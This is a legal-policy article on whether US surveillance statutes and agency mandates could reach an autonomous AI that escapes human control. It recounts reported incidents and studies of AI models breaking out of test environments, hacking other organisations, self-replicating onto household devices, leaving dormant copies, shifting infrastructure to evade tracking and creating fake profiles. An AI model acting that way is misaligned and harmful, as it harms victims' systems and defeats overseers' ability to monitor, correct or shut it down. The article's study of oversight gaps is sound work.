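# Legal authority and agency mandates for surveillance of an autonomous AI

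## What the law asks before the government may watch anyone

Surveillance law governs when public officials may intercept communications, search computers or collect records without the consent of the people concerned. In the United States, it rests on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and on statutes that Congress has passed since 1968. The legislators had people and their institutions in mind, such as criminal suspects, spies, terrorist groups, companies and foreign governments. They were not thinking of autonomous AI systems, which choose and carry out actions over time without a human directing each step.

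An autonomous AI may come to act against human interests without being told to, for example by breaking into computers. An official who wants to follow its activity will usually have to read messages, search machines or obtain logs that belong to somebody, which requires legal authority. There are several ways to get that authority, but all of them depend on a few basic facts about the target. When the target is software, those facts can be hard to establish or may not exist.

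### The four questions

An official who applies for authority to watch someone must state who the target is, which place, account or line the government will watch, what it suspects or hopes to learn, and which agency is applying. The target is the person or entity whose communications or activities the government wants to capture. The application does not always have to name the target; federal wiretap law requires the suspect's identity only "if known". The target's legal category also matters, because American citizens and companies have more protection than foreigners abroad. The government may be seeking evidence of a crime or the plans of a foreign government. Agencies have different mandates. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates crimes and foreign spies inside the country, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and the Central Intelligence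 Agency has no police powers.

Whether the government needs a court order, and what it must prove to get one, depends on whom it wants to watch, where that person is, and why. Suppose FBI agents suspect a man in Ohio of selling stolen passwords. They can take his phone number and the evidence of his offence to an ordinary federal judge. If his customer is a foreign intelligence service, they may instead go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and show probable cause that he is an agent of a foreign power. If the seller is a foreigner living in Lisbon, the NSA may be able to collect his messages overseas without an individual court order.

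### Warrants, probable cause and records

A warrant is a judge's written order that allows officers to search a place or seize things. Under the Fourth Amendment, a judge may issue one only if a sworn statement supports probable cause and the warrant specifically describes the place and the things. Probable cause is a reasonable factual basis for suspicion, more than a hunch but much less than the proof needed at trial. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court described it as "a fair probability" that officers will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search.

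How much an official must show also depends on the kind of information. The content of a communication is what the parties tell each other, such as the text of an email or the sound of a call. Records are facts about the communication, such as who contacted whom, when, for how long, and from which internet address. Officers generally need a warrant for content. They can often get records with a subpoena, or with a court order that requires less than probable cause. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of a phone's location history. For an AI agent, the instructions that one copy sends to another look like content, if they count as communications at all, and a list of the servers the agent contacted looks like records.

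Police use criminal surveillance to gather evidence of an offence. It often leads to a trial, where the defendant can challenge how the police obtained the evidence. Governments use foreign intelligence surveillance to learn about foreign states, terrorist groups and similar threats. Most of it never reaches a courtroom, and the people under surveillance seldom learn of it. The legal test also differs, because the judge in an intelligence case looks mainly at what the target is and who it works for.

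In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups it considers a security threat, but did not decide what it needs to wiretap foreign powers. Congress responded with the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (FISA), which created a separate system for foreign intelligence surveillance inside the United States. The Chief Justice designates eleven federal district judges to serve on the FISA Court, which hears the government's applications in secret, usually with no lawyer on the other side. To grant a traditional FISA order, a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power (one of seven kinds of government, group or entity) or an agent of one, and that the target is using or about to use the account or place to be monitored. The agency must also follow minimisation procedures, which limit what it may collect, keep and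 share about Americans. A later addition, Section 702, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual orders, until it expired on 12 June 2026.

FISA's general definition of "contents" includes the identity of the parties and the existence of a communication, which criminal wiretap law leaves out. A log entry showing that one server contacted another could therefore be a record under criminal wiretap law but contents under FISA, although FISA has a separate title for devices that capture only addressing information.

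### Tools, disobedient systems and systems with no operator

How well an AI fits these rules depends first on whether a human is directing it. The developer is the company or group that built the model. The operator is the person or organisation running a given copy, and need not be the developer. When an operator uses an AI to steal documents, the AI is a tool and the operator is the target of surveillance.

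An AI can also act against its developer's intentions while running on the developer's machines. The developer then has logs to hand over and may be legally liable, but no person intended the act. A copy might even run without an operator, on hardware it has no permission to use. Officials would then have no one to question, arrest, or order to stop it.

People who agree on most of the facts can still disagree about which description fits. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and "going to extreme lengths" for a narrow goal. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, calls the event "OpenAI's attack" and rejects the picture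 of "rogue" systems. It alleges that the company could have foreseen the result when it tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who made a similar point about an Anthropic case, saying the agents were doing "exactly what human beings told them to do".

The disagreement affects who the target of an investigation is. If the AI is simply an instrument of its developer, the natural target is an American company with a known address, and subpoenas may get much of what the investigator needs, although California's Attorney General complains that OpenAI provided very little in response to them. If the AI is acting on nobody's behalf, the investigator has to identify some other target.

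### What loss of control means

Writers on AI safety call the most serious of these situations loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, reserves the term for cases in which at least one general-purpose AI system operates outside the control of any person or body, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts this definition in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* but notes that the field has not agreed on one and that other authors use broader ones.

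Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, which can happen when many AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene. Surveillance matters most in adversarial cases. Gruetzemacher lists "enhanced monitoring" among the mildest responses to an adversarial system, well before shutting down networks or power, while the remedy for an accident is an automatic circuit-breaker like those that halt trading on a stock exchange.

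Everyday usage is looser. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers regard the July intrusion as the first real-world case, and the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The July intrusion probably does not meet the narrow definition, because OpenAI could deactivate the research prototype involved. The narrow sense is more useful for surveillance law, because the need to watch a system is greatest when nobody can switch it off. FISA's definitions include neither sense.

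### Three cases

In Case A, a foreign intelligence service runs an AI agent. The service's officers choose the goal, such as stealing documents from American defence companies, and the agent works out most of the steps itself. Something similar has already happened. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected a spying campaign, probably by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical operations against about thirty targets.

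In Case B, a model escapes from a US developer's test and breaks into other organisations' computers. The victims can see that the intruder is automated, but at first they do not know which model it is or whose. The July intrusion is the documented example. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first announced an attack by an autonomous agent system whose underlying model was unknown. Booth writes that the company went to the local police before it learned that the models were OpenAI's.

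Other incidents resemble parts of Case B. Booth reports that an Anthropic researcher received an email from a model that had gained access it was not supposed to have. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that some agents under test had carried out what it called "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people".

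Case C is a set of copies of an AI with no operator, running on machines in several countries without the owners' knowledge. Nobody gives the copies instructions or could turn them all off. No one has documented such a case. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says AI has already broken into systems and broken out of test environments, and lists full escape as still hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

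The experimental evidence supports "nearby". *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (Live Science, May 2026) covered a study in which the share of self-copying attacks that Anthropic's leading models completed from start to finish rose from 6 to 81 percent within twelve months. The share for OpenAI's models rose from zero to 33 percent. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested much smaller models on cheap household electronics. One model got itself working on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of this size could do many of the steps of copying themselves but made mistakes when combining them, while stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

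In October, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a malicious agent that looks for exposed AI models and hijacks them to mine cryptocurrency. This is probably the closest thing to Case C outside a laboratory. However, mined coins normally go to somebody, and if a person is collecting them, the agent is a criminal's tool and this is not Case C.

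### How an AI differs from a human target

Unlike a human suspect, an AI model can be run as many copies by anyone who has its file and enough hardware. The California Attorney General alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the July attack, and OpenAI attributed it to a combination of models. An applicant must decide whether the target is the model, a single copy, or the whole group acting together. The choice affects probable cause because copies of one model can do different work under different instructions. Evidence that one copy is attacking a bank is no reason to suspect another that is sorting invoices. Gruetzemacher also warns that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. A dormant copy sends no messages, so a wiretap would miss it and investigators would have to search the device.

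Much of American surveillance law depends on whether the target is American, but an AI has no nationality. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines a "United States person" as a U.S. citizen, a lawful permanent resident, a corporation incorporated in the United States, or an unincorporated association with a substantial number of such citizens or residents among its members. For an AI, an official could look instead to the nationality of the developer, the operator, or the owner of the host machine (the computer on which the AI runs or through which it acts), but these may differ. For example, a model built in California might run on a server in Germany after a thief in a third country copied it.

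Location also makes the law harder to apply. Each of FISA's four definitions of electronic surveillance refers to a location in the United States, whether of the person, the sender and recipients, the government's interception, or the device it installs. Booth writes that in the July intrusion, the agents kept moving the infrastructure that coordinated the attack from one online service to another. A copy of an AI can cross a border with only a network connection, whereas a human fugitive needs transport and usually papers. Zhou and Freeman expect that a population of copies on household devices might take days to double, but even a slow spread can cross borders, and the law that applies may change with the country.

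The host machines may belong to people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI found that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the July intrusion, one as a relay and another to store data. Zhou and Freeman's examples of possible hosts are smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, which sit in private homes, where the Fourth Amendment's protection is strongest. The people an AI corresponds with may be just as innocent. According to Fortune, agents that the AI Security Institute examined had created fake profiles, and people who reply to such a profile may believe they are writing to a human. An officer who intercepts the exchange reads their words too. Under FISA, anyone whose communications the surveillance captures is an "aggrieved person", not only the target.

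Ordinary wiretaps also pick up innocent people, such as a relative the suspect phones. But a human suspect usually has their own phone and home for the police to watch. In Case C every machine belongs to someone else, so even if the AI has no rights, the government cannot search for it without searching other people's property.

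## Deciding which agency opens the case

An agency needs a mandate to open a case before it can ask for a warrant to search those machines. Suppose a company tells the government that an automated intruder is moving through its servers and copying passwords, and that nobody knows who sent it. Several agencies might take an interest, but Congress or a President wrote each one's charter with some other threat in mind. Each agency's right to act therefore depends on what the intruder turns out to be, which is still unknown.

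### The FBI and federal crime

The report would most naturally go to the FBI. The U.S. Attorney General's *Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations* (2008), which are internal Justice Department rules, allow the FBI to investigate any federal crime that does not belong exclusively to another agency, investigate threats to national security, and collect foreign intelligence. One investigation can rest on all three grounds.

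An unexplained intrusion easily meets the requirement for a predicate, the facts an agency must have before its rules let it open an investigation. A supervisor may approve an investigation if a federal crime "has or may have occurred" and the inquiry may produce information about the crime or somebody's role in it, so agents do not need a suspect. They can also base the investigation on the victim, if a federal crime may be threatening a company's property or information. Breaking into servers is normally an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and on the first day nobody can rule out a human attacker.

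The criminal ground for opening a case is weaker once investigators learn that no human ordered the intrusion. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, interviewed lawyers and former officials about the July intrusion into Hugging Face and similar incidents. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not rely on the Act as it now stands for a charge. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told the models to hack anyone. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, thinks this defence works only once, because after a second or third incident a developer knows what its models can do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like a confession if one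 replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

These lawyers disagree about whether a prosecutor could win a conviction, but an FBI supervisor has the much easier task of deciding whether a crime may have occurred. In Case B, where a model escapes from an American developer, that possibility remains for as long as it is unclear what the developer's staff knew, and the FBI can properly investigate what they knew. In Case C, where copies run without an operator, agents will seldom be able to prove that nobody is behind them. The FBI will therefore probably still have criminal grounds to investigate after any realistic prospect of a charge has gone. But if the evidence did exclude every human culprit, the FBI would lose its simplest reason for keeping the file open, even if the AI were still active.

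Someone also has to tell the FBI. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) points out that no federal rule requires developers to report incidents with models they are still using internally. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, at least five days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, so the first complaint may well come from a victim. Hugging Face went to the local police, whom the FBI may assist in any matter that may involve a federal crime. Public reports do not settle whether the FBI then opened a case of its own. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported on 23 July that the bureau declined to comment. Four days later, the Hungarian daily Népszava ran an article whose headline said the FBI was investigating (*Már az FBI is nyomoz az AI-ügynök ellenőrizetlen támadása után*, 2026).

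### What agents may do at each level

The Attorney General's Guidelines divide the FBI's work into levels, and agents may use more intrusive methods as the factual basis gets stronger.

An assessment needs an authorised purpose but no particular facts. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, describes it as a way to find out whether a potential threat warrants an investigation. Agents may read public material, check government records, interview people, recruit informants and accept whatever a company volunteers. They may also conduct surveillance that does not require a court order. The only compulsory tool is a grand jury subpoena for the subscriber details of a telephone or email account. An assessment is still useful in an intrusion case, because a cooperative victim can hand over its logs on the first day.

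To open a preliminary investigation, agents need information or an allegation that a crime or a threat to national security may exist. The investigation lasts six months. The head of the field office can add up to six more, and FBI headquarters must approve anything beyond a year. At this stage, agents may work undercover, subpoena business records, obtain stored messages through the proper legal process, and install devices that record who contacts whom. They may not yet wiretap, carry out a search that needs a warrant, such as a search of a host machine, or use the part of FISA that covers targets abroad.

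A full investigation removes those restrictions and has no time limit. To open one, the FBI needs "an articulable factual basis" that reasonably indicates a crime or threat, and server logs that record an intrusion should meet that test immediately. Delay is therefore much more likely to come from the courts and from identifying the AI than from the FBI's own rules. If the subject is an American company and the case concerns a threat to national security, the FBI must notify the Justice Department's National Security Division within 30 days.

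The Guidelines also provide for enterprise investigations, which are full investigations of a group or organisation. Agents may examine its structure, finances, geographic reach and plans, and they would want to know roughly the same things about hundreds of cooperating copies of a model. However, the Guidelines were written with racketeers and terrorists in mind, and they refer to the group's "members, employees, or other persons". A cautious supervisor would probably open an ordinary full investigation into the intrusions to avoid arguing about whether the copies form a group.

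### Threats to national security

If the criminal ground fails, the FBI can turn to its national security role. The Guidelines define a threat to national security by a list of four items:

- "international terrorism";
- spying, sabotage, assassination and other intelligence activities, if someone carries them out for a foreign power, organisation or person;
- "foreign computer intrusion"; and
- a catch-all for "other matters determined by the Attorney General, consistent with Executive Order 12333" or an order that replaces it.

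Foreign computer intrusion covers scanning, probing or breaking into computers in the United States on behalf of a foreign power. Agents decide whether someone is acting on a foreign power's behalf by weighing how far that power provides control or policy direction, financial or material support, or leadership, assignments and discipline. Case A fits this definition well, because officers of a foreign intelligence service chose the AI's goal and presumably pay for its servers. The fit is weaker if the AI moves on to targets the officers never chose. If they lose control of it altogether, Case A becomes Case C, and the legal basis weakens as the AI becomes harder to stop.

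The definition of international terrorism might cover some acts by an autonomous AI. It applies to "activities" that endanger human life, break the criminal law, cross national boundaries and "appear to be intended" to coerce a population or a government. An AI that shut down hospitals in two countries and issued demands could meet this definition, since intent is judged by how the acts appear. The definition would not cover an AI that quietly copied itself from server to server, because it would have threatened nobody's life and made no demands.

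That leaves the fourth item for most of Case C, and for Case B once agents have traced the model to an American company. The Attorney General has a good argument for using it. The other items already cover terrorists, foreign spies and foreign hackers, so the fourth would be pointless if it went no further. The Guidelines also cite section 533 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, which lets the Attorney General direct investigations into official matters under the Justice Department's control. The main objection is that a determination must be consistent with Executive Order 12333, the presidential order on intelligence activities, which defines intelligence in terms of foreigners. But "consistent with" can mean "not contrary to", and an FBI inquiry into a domestic threat without a human author does not obviously contradict the order. This reading seems stronger, particularly while nobody knows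 where the AI came from. A court is unlikely to decide the point, because the Guidelines create no enforceable rights.

A determination would only open the investigation. Before intercepting anything, agents would still have to satisfy the wiretap statutes or FISA, whose tests an Attorney General cannot waive. The FBI does not need Congress to change its predicate for opening a case, because the Attorney General can rewrite the Guidelines. The FBI's Director, the Deputy Director or a designated senior official can also approve a departure from them, and in an emergency agents may act first and notify one of these officials afterwards.

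### The intelligence agencies

The NSA, the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence have narrower authority. The Attorney General's Guidelines define foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, foreign organisations, foreign persons or international terrorists. The National Security Act of 1947 and Executive Order 12333 use nearly the same words. The Act and the Order define counterintelligence as protecting against spying, sabotage and assassination by or for the same kinds of foreigners, and against international terrorism. None of these definitions includes an AI, so an agency must connect the AI to one of the foreign actors or terrorists they cover.

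The connection is plain in Case A because the agent's activity is the foreign government's activity, so the NSA may follow it as it follows the service's human hackers. Case B may have no foreign connection, since an American company built the model and its test went wrong in an American data centre. The developer's mistake is not foreign intelligence, even though the NSA might see some of the traffic abroad.

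Case C is harder to classify. The definition covers information "relating to" foreign organisations and persons, which a lawyer could read broadly. If a foreign laboratory built the model, the argument that the definition applies is fairly strong, because the model's behaviour reveals something about the laboratory's capabilities. If foreign companies own the host machines, information about the AI is also, loosely, information about activity on their networks. This second argument is weak, because the agency has no real interest in the owners, who are victims, and would be using their nationality as a pretext for studying the AI. It might still be the only argument available if an American model had spread to servers in Germany and Brazil.

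The CIA works mainly through human sources abroad. It could recruit an employee of a foreign developer or ask a friendly intelligence service what that service has seen, which would help in Case A and sometimes in Case C. The CIA could do little if the AI has no human associates. Inside the United States, statutes and Executive Order 12333 restrict the other intelligence agencies more than they restrict the FBI, and the Posse Comitatus Act generally bars the armed forces from police work.

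The Director of National Intelligence sets priorities for the intelligence agencies and brings their findings together. The National Security Act uses a broad term for this work, "national intelligence", which covers threats to the country's people, property and interests wherever an agency gathered the information. A report that combined FBI, NSA and company data on an autonomous AI would fit the term well. The term governs how agencies coordinate and share intelligence, but it does not authorise any agency to intercept a message that it could not otherwise intercept.

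The Director's office can also prompt the FBI to act by issuing an official foreign intelligence requirement, as can the President or the Attorney General. Under the Guidelines, such a requirement is enough for a full investigation, even without a suspected crime or threat. The information sought must still be foreign intelligence, so this ground also depends on the AI's foreign connection. Agents who rely on this ground alone must also deal openly with Americans and get their consent where practicable. They would therefore have to ask an American developer for help and could not surveil it secretly.

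### CISA and CAISI

Two civilian bodies have expertise in AI and intrusions but do not investigate them as the FBI does. One is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, which protects civilian federal networks and advises the companies that run infrastructure such as power and water. CISA can order a civilian agency to patch or disconnect a system, and can look for intruders on federal networks. These powers would matter if an autonomous AI attacked the government. In September 2026 the trade publication Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

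Outside federal networks, CISA depends mostly on consent. It can help a company remove an intruder, but if the intruder moves to another company, CISA cannot demand access there. In 2021 Congress gave it a narrow power to subpoena internet providers to find out who owns a vulnerable industrial or commercial device connected with critical infrastructure. Congress excluded home computers, household routers and other consumer devices, which are the machines Zhou and Freeman expect small models to be able to run on.

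The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests models. CAISI announced voluntary agreements in May 2026 that give it access to several leading developers' models before release, according to the consultancy EY. Its staff might recognise an intruder's behaviour from an earlier test, which could save the FBI days in Case B, but they may not recognise a foreign service's model or a stolen and modified copy. They have no power to demand logs from a developer or search a stranger's server.

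### The division of labour in a cyber incident

President Obama's 2016 Presidential Policy Directive 41 sets out which agencies lead the federal response to a cyber incident. The Justice Department leads "threat response", which means gathering evidence, identifying the attacker and looking for ways to disrupt the attacker. It acts through the FBI and a joint investigative task force that the FBI leads. The directive gave Homeland Security "asset response", which means helping victims protect and repair their systems and warning others at risk. CISA now does this work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. For a significant incident, the agencies form a joint coordination group.

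An autonomous AI fits this scheme more easily than it fits most of the law, because the directive defines a cyber incident by its effect on computers, networks and data and does not require a human attacker. On that reading, the FBI would lead the investigation in all three cases, at least while the problem involves intrusions. But an AI that earned money, rented servers lawfully and persuaded people to work for it might cause no cyber incident for months. The directive would then assign no lead agency, although the need to watch the AI could be just as great.

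The directive also assigns tasks to agencies without enlarging their powers. It can make the FBI responsible for identifying the attacker, but the FBI must still find a predicate in the Guidelines and get any court orders it needs. Because the directive dates from 2016, an official should confirm with the National Security Council's lawyers that no later directive has replaced or amended it. Order 14409, the main presidential order on AI security from 2026, does not mention the directive.

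### What Order 14409 assigns

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the text appears as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives tasks to many agencies:

- CISA issues directives to strengthen civilian federal networks and helps states and infrastructure operators to get defensive tools.
- The Treasury, with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, sets up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.
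- The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models".
- The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design a voluntary scheme, in consultation with CAISI's parent body, NIST, and others. Developers can use it to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners.
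- The Attorney General gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order gives nobody on this list the task of investigating an AI that acts on its own. It does not mention the FBI or the Director of National Intelligence, though the FBI keeps its existing authority because the order preserves the authority agencies already have. The tasks it assigns concern defending networks, testing models and punishing human criminals. Its prosecution clause refers to "anyone who utilizes AI", which describes an operator.

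The July intrusion exposed a further weakness in the testing scheme. OpenAI was still evaluating one of the models involved and had not released it, so access shortly before release could have come too late. Covino and colleagues recommend clarifying that the scheme applies when a developer first uses a model internally. The scheme would still be voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement.

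The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also raises doubts about resources. The order relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The roles of different organisations in technical work such as benchmarking are also unclear. A companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, followed on 5 June and directs the Defense and Energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology. Better-guarded data centres may prevent some escapes, but these tasks are again protective.

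### Later announcements

In September, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, were still calling for clear accountability in federal AI leadership and for protection of critical infrastructure against autonomous AI. On 29 September the President signed another executive order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications, so a lawyer searching for later directives will need to try both the old and new terms. Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the Vice President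 praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Days later, the Director of National Intelligence became the nearest thing to a lead official. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported on 4 October that the Director would head a new body whose members include the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary. Such a body could settle a dispute over which agency goes first, and its chair can steer intelligence collection through the requirements described above. It would be an odd choice to handle Case B, though, because the Director's legal responsibilities centre on foreign intelligence, while the evidence in Case B is held by an American company and its American victims. A presidential appointment also cannot widen what the agencies may collect under statute. The President could amend Executive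 Order 12333, but only Congress can change the definitions in the National Security Act and FISA.

### What the preparedness studies found

In 2024, well before the July intrusion, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Wasil and colleagues, examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. One of its three scenarios was loss of control, which was hypothetical at the time. The paper is now mainly of historical interest.

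The following year the research organisation RAND published a longer study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). It found that governments had no common framework for analysing these incidents and no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. Detection depended largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. The study recommends a shared definition, criteria for detection, and coordination among developers, AI safety institutes and "relevant government departments". Its summary does not specify which department would take charge.

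The FBI already has a low threshold for opening a case, but the government has no threshold for when an FBI case about a hacked company becomes a national emergency with someone senior in charge. If every agency treats the early incidents as routine, the FBI may have several small cases in different field offices, each about a different victim, and take some time to see that the intruder is the same.

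*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) offers a scale that could help decide which agency opens a case. The paper, from a think tank called the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven warning signs, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The scale runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures do not work. Signs seen only in laboratories count as level 1, isolated incidents in real use as level 2, and a consistent pattern across deployments as level 3. An official could tie duties to these levels, for example by requiring the FBI to notify the White House at level 3. But the levels have no legal force, and someone would need the authority to collect the evidence that distinguishes them.

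The institute also ran two tabletop exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concluded from them that there was a gap in knowledge about the consequences. They also note a Senate bill from September 2025 that would have the Department of Energy evaluate loss-of-control incidents. The department runs laboratories with strong technical staff but is not a general criminal investigator, so the bill would mainly add another agency to advise on cases rather than one to investigate them.

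Gruetzemacher's 2026 framework leaves out detection and verification and concentrates on what follows them. Gruetzemacher thinks that preparing stronger measures against an adversarial AI, such as shutting down networks, would require "national security-level authorization frameworks". That puts the final decisions near the President. The evidence for them would still have to come from an agency that had already opened a case, probably in response to an ordinary hacking complaint.

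The table compares the agencies across Case A (a foreign service's AI), Case B (an escaped American model) and Case C (copies with no operator).

| Agency | Mandate | What it may collect | Gap in Case A | Gap in Case B | Gap in Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Federal crimes, national security threats and foreign intelligence inside the United States | Volunteered information and records; messages and computer contents with the required court orders | Must link the AI to the foreign power | Criminal ground weakens if no person intended the intrusion | May need a determination by the Attorney General; separate rules apply in foreign countries |
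| NSA | Foreign signals intelligence | Foreign communications | Must show the foreign link | No mandate unless a foreign link appears | Must argue from a foreign developer or foreign hosts |
| CIA | Foreign intelligence, mainly from human sources abroad | Reports from sources and partner services | Sources may not know what the AI is doing | Little or no role | Few or no humans to recruit |
| Director of National Intelligence | Setting priorities and combining intelligence | Mostly what other agencies have lawfully gathered | Depends on the other agencies | Can share findings but cannot order secret collection on the developer | Can set requirements only for foreign intelligence |
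| CISA | Protecting civilian federal networks and advising infrastructure operators | Data from federal networks, volunteered data and the ownership of some vulnerable devices | Cannot pursue the foreign service | Cannot compel the developer to hand over logs | Cannot subpoena the ownership of home devices |
| CAISI | Testing models and developing standards | What developers provide voluntarily | Little use unless the service runs a model CAISI has tested | May not have seen an unreleased model | Might recognise the model but cannot trace its copies |

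## Deciding whether an AI counts as a person

An agency that has opened a case must next identify its target. American surveillance statutes usually describe the target as a "person", and each has its own definition of the word. If an autonomous AI fits the definition, a judge can consider whether it meets the other legal tests. If it does not, the agency must find a human, company or government to target instead, or use a power that does not require a person as its target. No published court decision appears to have settled whether an AI counts as a person under these statutes.

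### What the statutes mean by "person"

FISA defines "person" broadly, including any group or entity. The Wiretap Act, which governs the interception of communications in criminal cases, has a narrower list, set out in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for that Act. The Dictionary Act supplies a default for federal laws that leave the word undefined, except where "the context indicates otherwise".

| Statute | Who is a "person" | Is "entity" on the list? |
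|---|---|---|
| FISA | Any individual, group, entity, association, corporation or foreign power | Yes |
| Wiretap Act | Government employees and agents; any individual, partnership, association, joint stock company, trust or corporation | No, but it appears in the definition of a "user" |
| Dictionary Act | Individuals, and also corporations, companies, associations, firms, partnerships, societies and joint stock companies | No |

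An AI is not a corporation or a partnership, and "individual" normally means a human being. An AI could qualify as a person only under a broader word, and the broadest on any of these lists is "entity". In everyday English it can describe almost anything that exists separately, but lawyers tend to use it for bodies that the law treats as a unit, such as a trust or a government department.

FISA does not define "entity". In a 1992 law that lets victims of terrorism sue, Congress limited "entity" to those "capable of holding a legal or beneficial interest in property". An AI would fail that test because it cannot own property. FISA has no such limit, perhaps because Congress wanted a broader word or because nobody in 1978 saw a need for the limit.

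The Wiretap Act gives weaker support for counting an AI as a person. Congress left "entity" out of the definition of a person but used it a few lines later, where a "user" of a communications service is "any person or entity" with the provider's authorisation. Courts usually assume that Congress chose different words for a reason. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition—"Person"*, an archived page from a manual for prosecutors, describes the definition more broadly, as covering "natural and legal entities", and cites a 1968 Senate report for the view that Congress excluded only governmental units. Read literally, the report would count everything except governmental units as a person. But it was discussing the difference between officials and the departments they work for, and an AI is not a legal entity in any case.

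Whether an AI is a person may matter little in practice for deciding if its messages are communications. The U.S. Code defines an electronic communication as a transfer of data or signals and does not require a person at either end. The instructions that one copy of an AI sends to another therefore count as communications, and officials need legal authority to intercept them. The word "individual" is a more serious obstacle, because a judge must find probable cause that "an individual" is committing, has committed or is about to commit a listed crime before approving a wiretap.

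### How courts read these words

The leading case on "individual" is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012). An American had allegedly died under torture by Palestinian intelligence officers, and his family sued the Palestinian Authority under a statute that makes "an individual" liable for torture. The Court ruled unanimously against the family, holding that the word means a natural person unless Congress indicates that it intended more. The Dictionary Act supported this reading because it lists companies and similar bodies "as well as individuals", which implies that such bodies are not individuals.

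Ten years later, in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court applied *Mohamad* to an AI. Stephen Thaler had named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor in two patent applications. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an individual, so the court held that an inventor must be human. A judge would probably read "individual" in the Wiretap Act the same way.

The word "person" is more flexible. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), a council of prison inmates wanted to sue, without paying court fees, over the loss of free tobacco. The law let any "person" who swore to being too poor to pay avoid the fees. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only a human could qualify, although the Dictionary Act's definition of "person" includes associations. The Court pointed out that an association cannot take an oath and has no use for the necessities of life. It also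 discussed two earlier cases in which it had read "person" broadly because a narrow reading would have substantially frustrated the statute's purpose.

A government lawyer could make some use of *Rowland*. A surveillance target does not have to swear to or pay for anything, so the features that excluded the inmates' council have no equivalent in FISA. The argument from FISA's purpose, which is to gather foreign intelligence, is weaker than it first appears. In Case A, where a foreign intelligence service runs the AI, the agency can target the service, so reading "person" narrowly would do little to frustrate that purpose. In Case C, where copies run without an operator, there may be no foreign power to learn about.

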